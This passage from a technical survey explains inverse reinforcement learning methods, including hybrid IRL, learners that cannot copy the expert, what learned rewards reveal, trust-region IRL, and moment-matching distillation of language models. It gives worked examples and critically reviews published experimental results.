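Resetting a robot to an arbitrary state is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in a real kitchen. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) avoids resets by training the learner on a mixture of its own data and the expert's. The paper first shows that the policy search doesn't have to find the best policy for each reward.

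Suppose every candidate reward function for the tree gives 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at some other leaf. A learner that looks for the optimal policy must search the whole tree for the larger reward. As soon as it finds that leaf, the adversary moves the larger reward elsewhere, and the learner must search again. But the learner only needs to do as well as the expert, and it could do that by going left every time to reach the expert's leaf.

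Let $f_k$ and $\pi_k$ be the reward and policy in round $k$ of $K$, and let $\bar\pi$ be the equal mixture of the policies. If the true reward $r$ is in the class, then

$$J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\bar\pi)\le\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J_{f_k}(\pi_E)-J_{f_k}(\pi_k)\big]+\text{the adversary's average regret}.$$

The regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The sum is small if, on average, each round's policy does about as well as the expert under that round's reward.

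The HyPE algorithm fits action values to both the expert's data and the learner's own, so the learner sees examples of good behaviour even before it can produce any. The algorithm needs the expert's actions but no resets. With $M$ updates per round, its search error is of order $T^2/\sqrt M$, so $M$ must grow as $T^2$ to keep the performance gap linear in $T$. The guarantee also requires strong assumptions about the environment and the class of action-value functions.

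A second algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the environment from both sets of data. It then searches for a policy inside the model, where it can reset to any expert state. It interacts with the real environment only to improve the model and to compare the learner with the expert. But errors in the model can also compound quadratically.

Ren and colleagues gave each method 64 demonstrations on four simulated robots, again with random actions inserted. Their methods, HyPE and HyPER, reached the expert's performance much faster than ordinary matching, FILTER and IQ-Learn, and the difference was larger on harder robots. HyPER used 150,000 steps in the environment, compared with a million for the other interactive methods. Ren and colleagues suggest that HyPE and HyPER beat FILTER because these methods use the expert's actions as well as its states.

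In the large mazes, FILTER and the other interactive baselines got no reward. Ren and colleagues explain that FILTER's earlier success there relied on mixing in expert data. HyPE got some reward, but less than cloning unless it could use resets in the real environment. HyPER outperformed cloning without needing real resets, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. Cloning used no interaction, so it remains a strong baseline even in a task that requires long-range planning.

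### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Resets and hybrid training both assume that the learner can carry out the expert's policy. A robot may be unable to if it has shorter legs than its demonstrator or lacks the demonstrator's view of the road. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this case.

The objective itself can then lead to bad behaviour. Suppose the learner's car is too wide to pass the tree on the left. If it matches only the mean of $x$, it goes straight every time, which brings its mean as close as possible to $-0.3$. If it matches both $x$ and $x^2$, it goes right 30% of the time and hits the tree 70% of the time, because going right more often would increase the mismatch in $x$. A driver who only wants to miss the tree would always go right, but the worst-case objective also accounts for the possibility that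 the expert cares about being on the left.

Demonstrations are not the main obstacle. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method called STILE that compares every pair of candidate policies and finds the function that best separates each pair. It then picks the candidate whose averages on all these functions are closest to the demonstrations'. This is moment matching with a specially chosen class. A thousand candidates produce about a million functions, so the sampling error depends on the logarithm of a million instead of on the number of states. In the discounted setting, the gap is at most

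$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\|d_\pi-d_{\pi_E}\|_1$$

plus a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $d_\pi$ is the occupancy measure scaled to sum to 1. But STILE needs the exact occupancy measure of every candidate, and nobody can compare all pairs of neural networks.

No method is efficient for every policy class that excludes the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a result showing that, for such classes with up to $2^T$ members, the number of queries to the expert or to a simulator must grow in proportion to the size of the class in the worst case, even when each expert query returns an exact action value.

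Their own algorithm, GUITAR, therefore relies on a condition on the policy class. Let $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than policy $\pi$'s usual behaviour in that state under reward $r$. The completeness error is

$$\epsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,r\in\mathcal F}\Big\{\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_E}\big[\max_aA_r^\pi(s,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_E,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

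It measures how much improvement the learner misses on the expert's states because of its limited policies. A learner that cannot copy the expert may still have a small $\epsilon_\Pi$ if it has other actions that are nearly as good. With exact knowledge of the expert's state distribution, GUITAR's gap is at most

$$T\epsilon_\Pi+T^2\varepsilon+T\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal F|}{n}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the policy search and $n$ is the number of rounds. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first.

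The first term is linear in the horizon $T$, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe it, only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ does not grow with $T$. In the UNICYCLE task, suppose the learner cannot get its error rate below 0.1%. Over 100 steps, a wrong action reduces the total true reward by about 50 on average, so $\epsilon_\Pi$ is about 0.05 and the first term is about 5, close to the actual gap of 4.8. Doubling the horizon also doubles $\epsilon_\Pi$, so the first term quadruples. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not capture whether a policy can recover from its mistakes.

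### Choosing where to start

A limited learner may also gain little from starting practice in states the expert visits. For example, a humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not to reach that point on its own, so it would never use what it learned by practising the second half.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that the learner should start from states that its own best available policy would visit. That policy is unknown, but data from a similar robot may cover many of the same states, even if the robot was not very skilled. They prove that the usefulness of this data depends on the largest ratio between how often the best available policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the data. The data can therefore contain plenty of bad behaviour, provided that it also covers the states this policy visits.

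They tested this in a smaller maze, where either a barrier blocked the expert's route or a time limit kept the learner from reaching the second half. Starting from states the learner could reach was faster than starting from the expert's states, and it was the only interactive method that solved the more severely restricted maze. Another experiment changed the learner's limb lengths and joint ranges. This made resetting to the expert's states physically impossible, but GUITAR still learned faster than ordinary matching, and cloning did badly throughout. In these experiments the starting states came from an optimal policy for the restricted learner, which a designer would not normally have. Data that covers the useful states less well should give a smaller speed-up.

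## What the learned reward tells us about the expert

A learner that knew the expert's reward could plan for itself when circumstances change. Moment matching computes the adversary's reward along the way, but this usually shouldn't be read as the expert's. When the moments match perfectly, the adversary's reward may be zero.

### Why the reward vanishes at a match

At an equilibrium of the moment-matching game, neither player gains by changing strategy. With linear rewards, the learner's policy must therefore be optimal for the adversary's weights $w$. If the learner also matches the expert, the expert's moments are optimal for $w$ too:

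$$w\cdot\mu_E\;\ge\;w\cdot\mu\quad\text{for every achievable }\mu.$$

The moments achievable by policies and their mixtures form a convex set. If $\mu_E$ is in the interior of this set, some policy or mixture has moments $\mu_E+\delta w$ for a small positive $\delta$. Its return under $w$ exceeds the expert's by $\delta\|w\|_2^2$, which contradicts the inequality unless $w=0$.

For the driver with features $x$ and $x^2$, the achievable set is a triangle with corners at $(-1,1)$ for left, $(0,0)$ for straight and $(1,1)$ for right. The table shows which nonzero weights make each of three drivers optimal.

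| Left / straight / right | Moments | Position in the triangle | Nonzero weights $(w_1,w_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 10 / 30 | $(-0.3,\,0.9)$ | inside | none |
| 65 / 0 / 35 | $(-0.3,\,1)$ | on the top edge | $w_1=0$, $w_2>0$ |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | $(-1,\,1)$ | at a corner | $w_1\le0$, $w_2\ge w_1$ |

The driver who never hits the tree is exactly optimal for a nonzero reward. Its weights point straight out of the triangle's top edge, so they show that this driver wants to miss the tree. We learn less about a driver who always goes left, because three eighths of all weight directions make that corner optimal. One such reward is $-x-0.5x^2$, under which the driver would rather hit the tree than pass it on the right.

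Maximum-entropy IRL gives the 60/10/30 driver a weight of $-0.466$ when $x$ is the only feature. The weight can be nonzero because a learner with an entropy bonus randomises even when one route has a higher reward. For the driver who never hits the tree, no finite weight on $x^2$ is large enough, because the maximum-entropy model would still give the route into the tree some probability. The weight on $x$ also depends on which other features are included. Adding $x^2$ changes it from $-0.466$ to $-0.347$ for the same driver.

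Practical algorithms often end with nonzero weights because they stop before the match is exact. Abbeel and Ng published the weights behind the policies they selected in their highway experiment. The "nice" driver was meant to avoid collisions above all, then to prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road. The weights follow this order, with $-0.077$ for collisions, 0.032 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left. But for the driver who was only meant to stay in the middle lane, the right lane got $-0.51$ and the left lane $-0.28$, a preference for left over right that was not part of the driving style.

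Abbeel and Ng remark that most of the weights make intuitive sense. This is less surprising than it looks, because each policy is optimal for its own weights and the researchers picked policies that drove like the expert.

### What behaviour alone can settle

For a maximum-entropy expert, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping terms. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out that the logarithm of the expert's policy, $r(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, is one of the rewards that fit this behaviour. Behavioural cloning can estimate this reward without IRL.

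This reward is enough to compare policies in the original environment. A shaping term adds the same amount to every policy's value in a given state, so the differences between policies don't change. For the driver, always going left beats always going right by $\log2\approx0.69$ under every reward that fits. We can also predict that the driver would go right 75% of the time and straight 25% if the left route were closed.

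The log-policy reward fails when the consequences of actions change. Suppose a commuter at a junction can turn left to a bakery or right to an office. The commuter values the bakery at 2 and the office at 0, doesn't care about the turn itself, and turns left 88% of the time. The log-policy reward is $-0.13$ for turning left, $-2.13$ for turning right and 0 at both destinations, where the commuter has no more choices to make. If roadworks swap the two roads, the commuter will turn right 88% of the time. An agent trained with an entropy bonus on the log-policy reward will still turn left 88% of the time, so it will usually end up at the office.

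Researchers call a reward disentangled if it avoids this failure. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a disentangled reward as one that has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition law in a given set. A moment-matching guarantee bounds the difference in return only in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so it does not ensure that a reward is disentangled. A learner can match a person's moments in that environment and still have no basis for predicting what the person would do in another.

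### Rewards that fail even at home

Training a new policy on a learned reward can work poorly, even in the original environment. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy et al., 2024) used rewards from modern deep IRL methods to train new policies from scratch, and these policies were consistently much weaker than the expert.

Sapora and colleagues attribute the difficulty of training a new policy on the learned reward to how GAIL and its relatives save computation. Classical IRL fully optimises a policy for each new reward, whereas these methods improve the policy only a little between reward updates. Their final reward has therefore only had to correct a policy that was already close to the expert, but a new learner starts far from the expert. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) likewise warns that a converged discriminator cannot serve as a reward for training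 from scratch. Sapora and colleagues improved retraining by using an ensemble of reward networks, random policy resets and a more stable loss.

Even a correct reward may be slow to learn from. Shaping terms cancel in the difference between two returns, so the adversary's moment-matching objective does not favor rewards that are easier to learn from. Yet these terms can greatly affect learning. For example, with deterministic transitions and no discounting, adding $V^*(s')-V^*(s)$ to the reward, where $V^*$ is the optimal value function, makes the best action the one with the highest immediate reward. The learner then needs to look only one step ahead.

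Nobody knows $V^*$ in advance, so Sapora and colleagues search for a shaping term directly. Their evolution strategy tries random variations of the term and moves towards those that make retraining more efficient. This search worked better than using a strong policy's value network, perhaps because such a network is accurate only in the states its policy visits.

### Trust-region IRL

Trust-region IRL gets around the choice between full solutions and unreliable rewards by correcting the stored reward after each limited policy update. The correction relies on a lemma by Diwan and colleagues. If $\eta$ is the multiplier for the limit on the policy's movement, the best policy within the limit for a reward $r$ is also the best unrestricted policy for

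$$\frac{r+\eta\log\pi_{\text{old}}}{1+\eta}.$$

In the driver example, suppose the reward starts at zero and the learner takes each route a third of the time. With $\beta=10$ and a step of $\epsilon=0.5$, the updated rewards are 2.94 for left, $-6.02$ for straight and $-0.53$ for right. A policy fully optimized for these rewards would overshoot and go left 97% of the time. With $\eta=9$, the limited update gives a policy that goes left 47% of the time, straight 19% and right 33%. The corrected rewards are a tenth as large, at 0.29, $-0.60$ and $-0.05$, and the new policy is exactly optimal for them when we include the entropy bonus.

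The reward also survives at the end of training, when

$$r=\beta\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}}{\rho_\pi}.$$

With $\beta=10$, the driver's learner settles at 58%, 11% and 31%, which is slightly more random than the expert. Multiplying the small remaining mismatch by 10 gives rewards of 0.37, $-1.26$ and $-0.26$. As $\beta$ grows, the mismatch shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$, so the reward approaches the maximum-entropy reward instead of zero.

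Diwan and colleagues tested the method on five standard simulated robots, a four-legged Go2 robot, and a G1 humanoid that learned to walk and run from motion capture. On a scale where the expert scores 1, the method's interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was 0.788 over 20 random seeds per task. GAIL came second with 0.330, which gives the 2.4-fold improvement. A variant that follows the theory more closely scored 0.629, or 1.9 times GAIL's score.

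That aggregate leaves out successor feature matching, which Diwan and colleagues compare only in an appendix and only on the five standard robots.

| Robot | Trust-region IRL | Successor feature matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Walker | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The averages are 0.90 and 0.64, a ratio of 1.4. Trust-region IRL is still ahead, but by much less than the headline figure.

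### Retraining and transfer

To test the rewards themselves, Diwan and colleagues froze each one and trained new policies on it from random starts, first in the original environment and then in altered ones. They compared their method with AIRL and NEAR. NEAR learns a fixed reward from the demonstrations before training any policy, so its training and retraining scores are the same.

| Task | Test | Trust-region IRL | AIRL | NEAR |
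|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | training | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| | retraining | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| | maze flipped | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Ant | training | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| | retraining | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| | front legs shortened and disabled | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| HalfCheetah | training | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| | retraining | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| | headwind | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
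| | Martian gravity | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Hopper | training | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| | retraining | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Trust-region IRL did best in every retraining and transfer test. On Hopper, AIRL learned the better policy, but its reward was nearly useless for training a new learner, which shows that a method can learn a good policy without learning a good reward.

However, the comparison gives trust-region IRL an advantage. Diwan and colleagues used a version whose reward is linear in features from an encoder, and they report elsewhere that building in suitable features can greatly improve learned rewards. Both rivals also did poorly in training on most tasks, with only some seeds reaching meaningful performance, so some of their failures in retraining may come from a poor initial fit. On Ant, both trust-region IRL and AIRL scored higher with disabled legs than in the original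 environment, so the transfer scores don't measure reward quality alone.

Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between rewards that have the same optimal policy in the original environment but different optimal policies in others. In a grid-world test, the method recovered the expert's policy exactly, but it recovered the reward only up to this ambiguity.

### Limiting how far the reward moves

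Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit changes to the reward instead of the policy. They aim to increase the likelihood $\ell$ of the demonstrations at every update. If $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for the current reward $r$, they prove that a new reward $r'$ satisfies

$$\ell(r')\;\ge\;J_{r'}(\pi_E)-J_{r'}(\pi_r)-H(\pi_r)-C\max_{s,a}\big|r'(s,a)-r(s,a)\big|.$$

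The two sides are equal at $r'=r$, so any reward that raises the right-hand side also raises the likelihood. The guarantee assumes that the learner solves for each policy exactly.

The constant $C$ is so large that no new reward can raise the right-hand side. Changing every reward by at most $\delta$ improves the difference in returns by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $|A|$ actions, $C$ is larger than $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the penalty always outweighs the gain. If implemented exactly as written, the method never changes its initial reward, so the guarantee that the likelihood never falls holds trivially.

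Chen and colleagues observe that $C$ often makes the updates too small. Their practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces $C$ with an adjustable penalty and improves the policy with a few rounds of soft actor-critic. The evidence for PIRO's stability is therefore experimental.

That evidence is fairly good. With one demonstration per task and five runs, PIRO beat a dozen other methods on four of five standard robots. On Ant, it scored 5,967 against the expert's 5,926. The most similar method, which makes similar updates without the penalty, scored 5,383 on Ant, and PIRO outscored it by 1% to 18% across the five robots. PIRO also did best on four harder tasks, but stayed well below the expert. It scored 8.8 in the largest maze, against the expert's 11.5, and 254 when manipulating a pen with a robot hand, against the expert's 1,063.

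These scores measure the policy's true return, so they do not show that PIRO found the right reward. Chen and colleagues tested the learned reward separately. In a seven-by-seven grid where the true reward depends only on the state, the learned reward closely resembled the true one. They also added wind to a lunar lander simulation and retrained the lander on its learned reward. It generally landed well but failed in some of the examples shown, and they give no success rate.

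### Supplying the missing information

Better optimisation cannot remove the commuter's ambiguity, because the behaviour is the same whether the reward belongs to the left turn or to the bakery. One solution is to fix part of the reward in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) requires the average reward in each state, under a chosen reference policy $\mu(a\mid s)$, to equal a known value $g(s)$. The reference policy might always take one action whose reward is known, such as doing nothing. The paper's method, GenPQR, has two steps:

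1. Estimate $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ with a classifier.
2. Solve the recursion below for $Q$ by repeated regression, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is drawn from $\mu$.

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

The reward is then $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)Q(s,b)+g(s)$.

This reward is unique, but it is correct only if the assumed values are correct. If we set the rewards for the right turn and both destinations to zero, the method gives the left turn a reward of 2, and the resulting agent goes to the wrong place after the roadworks. If we set the bakery's reward to 2, the method correctly gives both turns a reward of zero, but then we must already know the bakery's reward.

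A second source of data can sometimes supply the values. A simulation with 20 actions combined 2,500 trajectories of behaviour with 5,000 trajectories that recorded outcomes but not actions. The outcomes reveal the average reward in each state. The mean squared error in the recovered reward was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR instead used one action known to have zero reward, and 2.25 for an earlier method that also relied on that action. Both normalisations were true by construction, so the experiment does not show what happens when one is wrong.

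Another solution is to watch the expert in a second environment. Let $a$ be how much more the commuter likes turning left than turning right, and $b$ how much more they like the bakery than the office. The frequency of left turns gives $a+b=2$ before the roadworks and $a-b=-2$ after them, so $a=0$ and $b=2$.

The two environments must differ enough. If the roadworks send the commuter down the other road only with probability $q$, the second observation gives $a+(1-2q)b$, and an error of up to $e$ in each observation can produce an error of up to $e/q$ in $b$. With $q=0.05$, the error in $b$ can be twenty times as large as $e$. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a more general result of this kind, in which the difference between two transition laws is measured by an angle, and the recovered reward transfers better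 to a new environment when that angle is larger.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one whose demonstrations should most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward. In the commuter's case, more data from before the roadworks would never separate $a$ from $b$, so the learner would choose demonstrations on the swapped roads. In experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known amount of randomness. If the expert departs from this model, the guarantees weaken in proportion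 to how suboptimal the expert is.

### When the expert makes mistakes

The assumption about how people err may be the weakest part of inferring human goals. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. A good fit does not show that the maximum-entropy model is right, because with a suitable reward the model can fit any policy that gives each action a positive probability.

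Under that model, the driver values left over straight by $\log6\approx1.79$ and left over right by 0.69, so avoiding the tree matters only about 2.6 times as much as choosing the preferred side. If the driver hits the tree 10% of the time through inattention, the model badly understates how much they want to avoid it. It also wrongly predicts that they would go straight 25% of the time if the left route were closed, since an inattentive driver would presumably still do so about 10% of the time.

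Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model the demonstrators' mistakes. They ask for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, then keep every reward consistent with all the limits. To make the limits comparable, they require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

| Rewards for left, straight and right | Shortfall of the 60/10/30 driver |
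|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.90 |

With a limit of zero, only the constant reward remains, as in the triangle. Raising the limit to 0.05 also admits the reward for missing the tree, but not the rewards for going only left or only straight. Some rewards that slightly favour hitting the tree, such as 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, still qualify. A second driver who always goes left and is known to be optimal would rule these out.

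Several poor demonstrators can therefore reveal more together than any of them alone. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the others. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method rewards what the demonstrators usually did, and nearly all of them walked past any given portal.

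A constant reward would get zero, the best possible score, on this measure. To avoid selecting one, Kim and colleagues choose, from the rewards that remain, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately bad policy. The method also depends on the declared limits, which can exclude the true reward if they are too strict and exclude very little if they are too loose. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on validation data.

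## Moment matching for language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The expert can be the people who wrote a collection of texts, or a large "teacher" model that a smaller "student" learns to imitate.

### Text as a decision process

Some of the difficulties of robotics disappear with language models. The next state is the current text plus the chosen token, so the learner knows the transitions exactly, and plain and causal entropy are equal. The learner can also restart from any point in an expert's text, whereas a real robot usually cannot restart from an arbitrary point in a demonstration.

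Other difficulties get worse. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible texts of 200 tokens. Dynamic programming doesn't help to sum over them, because it relies on different trajectories reaching the same state, and only one sequence of tokens produces each text. There is also no agreed list of features that make an essay good, whereas a designer can list what matters in driving.

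Mistakes also stay in the text. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out that a model that can only append tokens cannot return to exactly where the expert would have been. They cite an earlier method, SequenceMatch, that adds a token for undoing the previous choice. A model without this token can still write a correction, so how much a wrong token matters depends on the reward. It may matter little if the reward depends only on the final answer.

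### What next-token training matches

Next-token training raises the log-probability of each token in the expert's text, given the expert's preceding tokens. This is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss. It compares actions only on the expert's states, so it is an off-Q method. When the texts are demonstrations of a task, it is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

It nevertheless controls more than single tokens. Let $k_i$ be the KL divergence of the expert's next-token distribution from the model's at position $i$, averaged over the expert's texts. By the chain rule for probabilities,

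$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\text{text})\,\big\|\,p_\pi(\text{text})\big)=\sum_i k_i,$$

and the right-hand side is the next-token loss minus a constant. Minimising that loss therefore minimises a divergence between distributions over whole texts.

Wulfmeier and colleagues split the KL divergence between discounted state-action distributions into a next-token term and a state term, and describe the state term as what IRL adds. But the state in a language model is all the text so far, so the divergence between the states at any position is the sum of the expected next-token divergences at earlier positions. The discounted sum of these state divergences is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted next-token term. With this divergence, matching the states therefore changes only the scale of the objective.

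The choice of objective matters when the model cannot match the expert exactly. Suppose the expert always writes "however" at one point and the digit 7 at another. A model that writes "but" instead of "however" 10% of the time has the same loss, $-\log 0.9\approx0.105$, as one that writes a wrong digit 10% of the time. A reward class in which the two words are interchangeable would penalise only the second model. Training on the model's own text also covers what it writes after a wrong digit, a situation that never occurs in the expert's text.

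In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) study models that cannot represent the expert. They measure the ratio of the learned model's error to that of the best model in the class. Under next-token training, this ratio grows with the length of the text. A more robust version of next-token training limits the growth to roughly linear, and no next-token objective can do better. Other estimators can keep the ratio constant, given unlimited computation.

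### Moment-matching distillation

In robotics, on-Q matching needs an expert who will label every state the learner reaches. A teacher model does this easily, because it can compute its probabilities for the next token after any text. Jia (2024), in *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models*, uses this to play the off-Q and on-Q games together. The student minimises the sum of the two worst-case gaps. One test function, $f_1$, compares the two models' choices of token on the teacher's text, and another, $f_2$, compares them on the student's. Each $f$ is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. In the larger experiments, each has the same architecture as the student. Training goes as follows:

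1. Fine-tune the student on reference answers.
2. Generate an answer from the teacher and one from the student, and take a gradient step on $f_1$ and $f_2$ to increase the gaps. Do this about five times, with a tenth of the student's learning rate.
3. Generate new answers from both. On the teacher's answer, make tokens with high $f_1$ more likely. On the student's answer, make the chosen tokens less likely if the total gap under $f_2$ is positive, and more likely if it is negative.
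4. Return to step 2.

Jia proves that if $|f| \le 1$, the worst-case gaps are at most the total variation distances between the token probabilities, and argues that matching moments can therefore work better than minimising total variation. But if $f$ can be any function within this bound, the gaps equal the distances, as in the earlier formula for cloning. Any advantage must come from networks that cannot represent every such function and so miss some differences.

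The main experiment distilled OpenLLaMA-7B into OpenLLaMA-3B using 15,000 instructions with answers. GPT-4 graded the first three tests below. The last two used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

| Method | Trained to match | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna | S-NI | UnNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | | 58.8 | 56.7 | 46.2 | 36.3 | 38.5 |
| SFT | reference answers | 46.8 | 40.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 28.6 |
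| KD | teacher's probabilities, on reference answers | 43.9 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 29.3 | 23.4 |
| SeqKD | teacher's text | 50.2 | 46.8 | 38.8 | 29.7 | 27.8 |
| ImitKD | KL, on student's text | 53.7 | 45.0 | 41.7 | 33.1 | 28.7 |
| MiniLLM | reverse KL, by policy gradient | 58.7 | 51.8 | 44.2 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| GKD | Jensen–Shannon, on student's text | 57.6 | 52.4 | 45.5 | 36.8 | 34.8 |
| DistiLLM | skewed KL, adaptive mixture of texts | 59.2 | 53.4 | 46.3 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
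| Moment matching | action values, on both texts | 59.8 | 54.2 | 47.8 | 38.7 | 39.1 |

Moment matching scored highest on every test, but its lead over the next best method was only 0.6 to 1.5 points, and the GPT-4 scores varied by about a point across three training runs. MiniLLM, GKD and DistiLLM also achieve most of its 13-point gain over SFT on Dolly, which suggests that training on the student's own text matters more than the choice of moments. The student also outscored its teacher on four of the five tests, so the scores measure something besides the imitation gap. Moment matching led again when Jia distilled GPT-2 XL into a model one-thirteenth its size.

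Jia then distilled a 2.8-billion-parameter T5 model into small, base and large students for three tasks. For translation, Jia used a multilingual version of T5 instead.

| Task | SFT | Best rival | Moment matching | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries (ROUGE-L) | 40.6 / 47.3 / 49.8 | 42.6 / 49.4 / 52.1 | 43.7 / 50.4 / 52.7 | 52.5 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 21.5 / 30.1 / 33.7 | 22.7 / 31.2 / 35.5 | 23.7 / 32.4 / 36.0 | 35.2 |
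| Commonsense questions (accuracy) | 52.4 / 57.5 / 60.7 | 56.3 / 61.2 / 63.6 | 58.2 / 62.9 / 65.3 | 64.5 |

In the fairest test of the objective, which changed only the distance measure, moment matching beat KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation, whether training used the teacher's text or the student's. Using both improved the results further. However, moment matching requires extra gradient steps and two additional networks in memory.

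When the teacher is a commercial model, the student's developer usually gets its text but not its probabilities. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on that text as the standard approach. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead train a discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and use its score as the reward. Their 14-billion-parameter student performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation. The learned discriminator reintroduces instability, and the method needs a round of ordinary fine-tuning first. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) steadies the reward by keeping comparisons with the student's older answers, much as AdRIL keeps a pool of old trajectories.

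### Matching the features of a continuation

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, need neither a teacher nor a discriminator. Their features are the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model, taken at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. For every context $c$ from the training data, their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), matches the average features of the model's continuations to those of real ones:

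$$\mathbb E_c\Big\|\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim\pi}[\phi(c,\hat y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_E}[\phi(c,y)]\Big\|_2^2.$$

Matching averages for each context is stricter than matching them over all texts, which a model could do by giving good answers to the wrong prompts. The data contain only one real continuation per context. Using it in place of the expert's average adds the variance of real continuations to the loss, but the model doesn't affect that variance, so the gradient stays correct on average.

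With the 2-norm ball, the witness again has a formula. If the model generates $n$ continuations, the reward for the $j$th is

$$r_j=2\,\phi(c,\hat y_j)\cdot\Big(\phi(c,y)-\frac1{n-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\phi(c,\hat y_i)\Big),$$

its similarity to the real continuation minus its average similarity to the others. The second part discourages the model from writing the same thing every time. Each continuation is only eight tokens long, and the model starts them from many points in the same text at once. EBFT therefore relies on expert resets and sees only a short stretch of its own mistakes.

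The table shows the best results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned from 100,000 programming questions with solutions. The last row shows results from reinforcement learning (RL) with unit tests as the reward.

| Method | Held-out next-token loss | Feature mismatch | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| SFT | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
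| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| RL with unit tests | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |

EBFT performed as well as RL without running any tests. It also had a lower next-token loss than SFT, which trains on that loss directly, even in a run where EBFT's objective had no next-token term. Jelassi and colleagues explain that their rescaling of the features makes the objective approximate a $\chi^2$ divergence, which is close to the KL divergence when the model's distribution is close to the data's. This explains why the two objectives would agree, but not why EBFT did better. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the methods made the same number of passes through the data and each EBFT update takes longer.

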